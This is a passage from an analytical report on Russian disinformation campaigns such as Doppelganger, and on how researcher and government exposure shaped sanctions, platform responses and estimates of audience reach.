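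Public reports also supplied evidence for sanctions. France first published VIGINUM's findings on RRN in June 2023, and the EU listed SDA and ANO Dialog about six weeks later. Miguel and colleagues credit reports by VIGINUM and Meta with prompting the sanctions. The November 2026 listings followed further leaks and investigations.

Some of the evidence would have disappeared if researchers had stayed silent and left the matter to the platforms. Meta removes advertisements from its public library a year after they last run, so the comparison with SDA's cartoons was possible only because AI Forensics and Reset Tech had saved their own copies.

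Exposure achieves much less when a company ignores it. In September 2024, Nazari and his colleagues told X how to recognise Doppelganger's accounts, and three months later the same method still worked. Nazari found that Meta had responded much better. Weak coordination among governments adds to the problem. EU DisinfoLab (2026) blames fragmented enforcement, among other things. It recommends a reliable way to pass evidence to EU sanctions officials and coordinated monitoring of companies' compliance.

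Nobody appears to have tested whether the official announcements about Doppelganger or Meliorator made readers more sceptical. A survey like the one on DC Weekly could do so by showing half the participants a government warning before they read a fake article. That would measure a warning's effect more directly than arguing over an election result, as commentators did after the Slovak recording.

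The risk that Rid describes is a reason to change how researchers and governments publish their findings. Domain names, payment details and account lists help platforms and prosecutors, but large audience estimates mostly help SDA. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), for example, estimates that a typical Doppelganger story reaches between 1.5 and 2.7 million people, based on subscriber numbers and documented campaign activity. A subscriber may never open the post, and the Telegram channels in the estimate already had large pro-Kremlin audiences. According to SDA's advertising records from 2022, its advertisements appeared on screens at least 15.2 million times but produced only about 74,000 clicks, or roughly one for every 200 appearances.
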